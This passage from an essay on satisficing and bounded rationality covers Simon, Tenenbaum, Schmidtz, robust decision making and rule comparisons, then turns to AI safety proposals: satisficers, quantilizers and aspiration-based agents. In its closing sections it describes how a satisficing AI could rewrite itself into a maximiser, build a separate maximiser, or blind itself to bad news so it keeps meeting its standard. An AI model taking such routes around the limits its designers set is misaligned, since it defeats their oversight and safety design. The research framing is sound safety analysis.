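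But finding an optimum doesn't always require a complete policy, as another of Pollock's examples shows. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2, and removing a block earns $100. A press always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only one time in ten, and each block has an even chance of being greasy. The agent has 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to see which blocks are left. A complete policy would have to cover more than 10^744 states of knowledge. Yet Pollock reports that everyone he asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. A first press gains $53 on average, while pressing again for a block known to be still on the table gains only $8.

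For harder problems, *Locally Global Planning* (2000) proposes merging all the agent's current plans into one "master plan" and judging a new plan by how much it adds to the value of the whole. For example, recharging a battery adds little if the agent already plans to replace it soon. Thirty plans of ten steps each make a master plan with only 300 instructions, which an agent could improve as it goes along. This fits the aim of Pollock's book *Thinking about Acting*, which is about how agents should decide given their actual cognitive limits. But an agent that considers one new plan at a time may get stuck at a local optimum, because the next improvement may require replacing several plans at once.

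## Satisficing and other rules that do not maximise

The agents in the last section still look for a maximum. A satisficer settles for an option that meets a set standard.

### Simon's model

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people facing complex choices do the calculations that economic theory attributes to them. In his alternative model, the agent has an aspiration level that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. A person selling a house, for example, might set theirs at $15,000. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

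The aspiration level can change from one choice to the next. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so an agent that keeps failing will probably accept something eventually. The agent can also respond to failure by looking for options it hadn't considered, and Simon calls an agent that relies more on this "persistent".

A rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon responds to this objection by noting that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. A seller who knew how likely every future offer was could calculate the best minimum price, as in the earlier example with search costs. Simon's seller doesn't know this, so they start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust the price until an offer meets it.

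Satisficing can require far less search than maximising. In the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 lines of play. Simon searched only for a move that leads to a clearly won position, and in two test positions he had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

Simon's model also doesn't need a single scale of value. Someone comparing jobs can set minimums for salary, climate and prestige, and accept a job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

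None of this implies the much more controversial claim that a rational agent may choose a worse option when it knows of a better one that requires no extra effort or resources.

### Whether a rational agent may take less than the best

Tenenbaum distinguishes two rules in *Acting and satisficing*. The general rule allows an agent to choose any option above some threshold, simply because it is good enough. The restricted rule allows this only in certain situations.

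His example is again a house sale. It seems reasonable to accept $150,000 even if waiting longer would probably bring more. But if one buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, that differ only in price, it would be irrational to take the lower one. The general rule permits it, because $150,000 is good enough in both cases. The restricted rule can treat the cases differently, because only in the first does the higher price require more waiting and anxiety. But a maximiser can also say that in the first case the seller wants peace of mind as well as money, and accepting $150,000 gives the best combination of the two.

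The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing in his book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, quotes Slote's argument that a person determined to get the most out of every situation "will take pains and suffer anxieties" that a more casual person avoids. This is probably true, but a maximiser would also count those pains and anxieties against an option. Slote later changed his mind about satisficing.

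Schmidtz sees little point in satisficing when the options are already known and ranked. He treats it as a rule for when to stop searching. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first adequate meal, while an optimiser continues to the end of the line or until time runs out. An optimiser who allows for the time and effort of searching may stop at the same meal, but has to estimate the chance of finding a better one. The satisficer only has to judge whether the meal in front of them is adequate. One of Schmidtz's colleagues listed the features he wanted in a house, decided to buy the first that had at least 85% of them, and bought the first house he saw because it scored 85%.

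Schmidtz argues that satisficing in one part of life serves the aim of making life as a whole go as well as possible, which he calls a global optimum. Searching for the best toothpaste, for example, takes time from something more important. He also notes that circumstances often don't determine an optimum even for a narrow goal. There is no best house to find until the person looking has decided how long to look, how much to spend and which neighbourhoods to consider. His account still has a maximum at the level of a whole life, although Savage and Pollock thought that nobody could compare all the possible plans at that level.

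Even a sensible stopping rule can lead to a poor choice. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, imagines someone looking for a conference hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. Following this rule, they reject an excellent $100 room six miles away, then accept a barely adequate one near the top of the price range. One response is that any choice produced by a rational procedure is rational. Thorstad thinks this conflates the procedure with the choice, which we should judge separately.

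Tenenbaum thinks that in long projects with vague aims, satisficing is right for reasons that don't depend on maximising anything. Suppose Mary wants to run a marathon, with no exact date or finishing time in mind, and has 200 mornings on which she could train. A morning in bed is pleasant, and no single morning seems to decide whether she succeeds, so one more morning off always looks better. But if she takes them all off, she will fail. Tenenbaum argues that maximising is impossible in such cases, and that a rational person has to aim for enough.

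A maximiser could answer that every missed morning slightly lowers Mary's chance of finishing. If finishing is worth 1,000 to her and a morning off is worth 1, she should stop taking mornings off once another would lower that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. This answer works for finishing a race, which either happens or doesn't. It is less convincing when the aim is vague, as with baking a good cake, because there may be no fact about exactly which cakes count as good. Tenenbaum's argument seems to be the best of these defences, though it covers only projects with vague aims.

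### Robust satisficing

Some policy analysts recommend satisficing under what they call deep uncertainty, where people can list plausible futures but can't reliably say how likely each one is. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines Robust Decision Making, which the RAND Corporation developed around 2000. The method looks for a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures.

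In an early application, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared three ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, subsidies for efficient technology, and both together. They simulated an economy of individual energy users and chose 1,611 combinations of settings to represent the plausible futures. They then varied the five settings that mattered most and measured each policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for the same future. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if users had different preferences and the new technologies either became much more efficient at scale or let users learn by adopting them.

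Suppose three policies have the following regrets in four futures (the numbers are invented), and the analyst counts a regret of 10 or less as small.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Policy B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Policy C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Policy B is acceptable in every future, so a robust satisficer chooses it, although A has a lower average regret, 7.5 compared with 8.

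If B were unavailable, A would be acceptable in three futures and C in one. But an analyst who divided the fourth future into five versions would find C acceptable in five futures and A in three. Counting futures therefore treats them as equally likely, an assumption the method was supposed to avoid. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed choosing the first step that keeps open the largest share of the acceptable long-term outcomes. They noted that this is the same as maximising expected utility when all outcomes are equally probable and have a utility of 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing gets its appeal from hidden probabilities of this kind.

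They also ask why the rule should involve satisficing at all. An agent could care about robustness and still optimise, for example by choosing the policy that is best under the largest number of probability assignments. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy in each future, so a robust satisficer who measures regret still needs to know how good that best policy is.

### What a standard repairs

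The main advantage of satisficing is that some option always meets a standard set below the supremum, even when no option is best, as in the undiscounted button problem.

But an agent often doesn't know the supremum, so it may set an aspiration level that nothing meets. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a learning rule that shows what can then happen. To score an action, the agent subtracts the aspiration level from the action's average payoff and multiplies the difference by the share of past trials in which it chose that action. It then takes the action with the highest score. If the average payoff is below the aspiration level, the score is negative, and it is closer to zero for actions the agent has rarely tried.

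Suppose one slot machine pays 0.4 on average and another 0.6. With an aspiration level of 0.5, only the second has a positive score in the long run, so the agent settles on it. With a level of 0.7, the machines fall short by 0.3 and 0.1 on average. The agent keeps switching between them so that their scores stay about equal, and it plays the worse machine a quarter of the time. With a level of 0.3, both machines are satisfactory and the agent may settle on either. Simon's adjustment would eventually lower a level of 0.7 until the better machine met it. But in a repeated number-choosing game, the same adjustment would raise the level for ever, because every standard is easy to meet.

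Satisficing also helps when a ranking has gaps, because an agent only needs to divide options into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Patricia can accept either the artist's life or the banker's without comparing them. Cycles are harder to avoid if the standard comes from the ranking. With the three flats described earlier, "at least as good as Flat Y" admits X and Y but excludes Z, even though Z beats X.

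When outcomes depend on chance, the agent usually has to check whether an option's expected utility meets its standard, so all the problems with expectations still apply. The St. Petersburg gamble meets every finite standard, while the Pasadena game has no definite value to compare. Simon's own rule avoids probabilities by requiring every possible outcome to be satisfactory, but then even a tiny chance of disaster disqualifies an option.

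Finding out whether any option meets a standard is not always easier than finding the maximum. Velupillai (2010), in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*, recasts satisficing as a series of yes-or-no questions for a computer, and argues that satisficing is the general case and optimising a special one. For example, a salesman can ask whether any route through all his cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Checking a given route is easy, but no known method quickly answers the question for every large set of cities.

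An agent that could tell, for every standard, whether any option exceeds it could also compute the supremum. If all values lie between 0 and 1, it could ask whether any option is worth more than 0.5, then more than 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Ten answers would locate the supremum to within a thousandth. As described earlier, Madani and colleagues proved that no program can always answer this question when the agent can't see which state it is in, even with discounting. Such an agent would do better to aim within epsilon of the supremum than to insist on a fixed standard.

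The standard also does not determine which acceptable option to take. If the agent takes the first one it finds, its choice depends on the order of the search. The standard also needs a justification, which was the difficulty with Jove's minimum standard for worlds.

### Satisficing as a kind of maximising

Some people doubt that satisficing is distinct from maximising. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong's 2011 essay about AI agents, points out that we can define a new utility that is 1 if the old utility exceeds the satisficer's standard and 0 otherwise. The satisficer then appears to maximise the new utility.

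This is correct if the agent knows what each option leads to, because all acceptable options tie for first place. It is not always correct when chance is involved. Suppose an agent wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. An option with a 90% chance of making ten and a 10% chance of making none meets this standard, so the agent can stop there. An agent that maximises its chance of having at least 9 paperclips would not stop at 90%, because 99% is better. If it can always raise the chance a little further without reaching 100%, it again has no best option.

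Any rule, even "take the option that comes first in the alphabet", can be described as maximising if we assign 1 to every option it allows and 0 to the rest. We therefore learn nothing about how an agent chooses from the fact that its rule can be described this way.

A more useful approach, known as higher-order game theory, treats a choice rule as a function. The rule takes a payoff function, which gives every option a value, and returns the set of options the agent might choose. The usual rule, argmax, returns the options with the highest value. The table shows other rules of the same form, applied to four options worth 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and to the button problem.

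| Rule | Chosen from the four options | Chosen in the button problem |
|---|---|---|
| The highest value (argmax) | 0.7 | Nothing |
| At least 0.75 | Nothing | Press at step 4 or later |
| Within 0.25 of the supremum | 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 | Press at step 4 or later |
| At least as good as a default worth 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 | Press at step 2 or later |

Argmax can therefore output the empty set, as can a fixed standard that is too high. The other two rules always allow at least one option here, but they need extra information. Doubling every value, which only changes the scale, doesn't affect argmax or the comparison with the default option. But it makes three of the four options meet the standard of 0.75, and the option originally worth 0.5 is no longer within 0.25 of the supremum.

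### Satisficers that build maximisers

AI safety researchers became interested in satisficing because an AI system that maximises a badly chosen objective might go to harmful extremes. An agent that wants only 9 paperclips seems to have less reason to take over a factory. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that a limited goal like this doesn't make an agent safe if it can rewrite itself. A maximiser gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, so becoming a maximiser is a simple way for a satisficer to meet its standard.

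In an example from the comments, Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. She would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her standard. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and expect 9, so Sally can meet her standard by rewriting herself as a maximiser before the toss.

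Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete policy before the toss, as an updateless agent would. "Refuse the first offer" is then the only policy that meets her standard, so she behaves like a maximiser anyway. If losing the toss had given her 9, she could have met her standard and remained a satisficer.

The essay's title is therefore too strong. A satisficer that already expects to meet its standard has no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser, but it also has no reason to avoid it, since the rule permits every acceptable option, including building a separate maximiser to do the work. Requiring the agent never to let its expected utility fall below the standard doesn't solve this. As someone pointed out in the comments, an agent that had met its standard could then blind itself so that no bad news could lower its expectations.

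### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for choosing among good options, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts with a base distribution over actions, for example the probability that a human worker would take each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. Taylor calls this agent a quantilizer. If q is 1, it imitates the worker, and as q shrinks towards zero it behaves more like a maximiser.

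Keeping only a fraction q of the base distribution makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause, even if the utility function omits that harm. The limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

Suppose a worker is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, and one of them does damage of 1 million that the utility function leaves out. The worker's expected damage is 1,000. If the harmful action has the highest expected utility, a maximiser takes it and does damage of 1 million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 actions with the highest expected utility, so it has one chance in 100 of taking the harmful one, and its expected damage is 10,000. A quantilizer's expected damage is never more than 1/q times the worker's, and Taylor proved that quantilizing has the highest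 expected utility of any strategy that guarantees this limit.

A quantilizer doesn't need a maximum either. Suppose the base distribution in the button problem assigns probability 1/2 to pressing at step 1, 1/4 to pressing at step 2, and so on. The top eighth consists of pressing at step 4 or later, so a quantilizer with q = 1/8 presses at step 4 half the time, at step 5 a quarter of the time, and so on. This rule is well defined, but it depends on q and on the base distribution, neither of which comes from the agent's preferences.

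MIRI thinks a quantilizer could also avoid Armstrong's problem. If a worker would almost never hand a task over to a maximiser, a quantilizer is unlikely to do so. But this protection depends on the base distribution. If the worker causes a disaster one time in 50, a limit of 100 times that risk is above 100% and rules nothing out. *When to use quantilization* describes the method's assumption that people may forget some failures when they write the utility function, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

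Repetition weakens the guarantee. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes three choices separately, it can make a particular sequence of three actions 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead quantilizes over whole sequences of actions, and gives an algorithm for Markov decision processes whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. Quantilizing in that setting is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, how to train a quantilizer with machine learning is an open problem, according to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

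### Agents that aim for a target

In *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues give the agent a target. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number. If one action leads to an expected total of 4 and another to 12, an agent with a target of 10 can take the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. After each step, it can set a new target for the remaining steps so that the overall expectation stays at 10. The target can also be a range.

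Such an agent has no reason to push the quantity above its target or to keep making success more certain. Usually many policies hit the same target, so the designers can choose among them by separate safety criteria, whereas a quantilizer chooses at random.

A target for the expected total doesn't limit the extremes, however. A 1% chance of 1,000 paperclips, and otherwise none, has the same expected total as 10 for certain. The agent must also know whether its target is achievable, which means finding the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach. It may therefore have to solve the maximisation problem, at least approximately, even though it doesn't act on the solution. An overly ambitious target can also be dangerous, since making exactly a trillion paperclips still takes a great deal of metal.

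### Whether language models hold a quantity at a target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can follow an instruction to keep a quantity at a target. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple simulations of 100 steps, with ten runs of each. In one simulation, the model had to keep a single quantity close to its target while random changes moved it up or down. At each step the model chose how much to add, and if the quantity was too high, it had to add nothing and wait. Both models mostly succeeded.

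The models often failed with two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps, then started adding to the second when it was already too high, and finished with it 227 above the target. In another, it added increasingly large amounts to the second quantity, up to 325 in a single step, and finished with it 10,978 above the target, while the first was only 3 above. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed more mildly in one run, where it only ever added 0 or 7 and let the second quantity stay about 15 too high for several steps.

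In a different simulation, increasing either of two totals was always better, but with diminishing returns, so the models should have kept the totals in balance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 and 1,105.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred, and they print only runs selected to illustrate failures. The models they tested are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the results may not apply to current systems. The cause of the failures is also uncertain. The models may have fallen back on maximising, or they may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions, which the simulation kept showing them. Copying would explain the run in which the additions grew by 5 at a time.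 It would also mean the model was not maximising anything, since every addition took it further from the target it had been told to hold.
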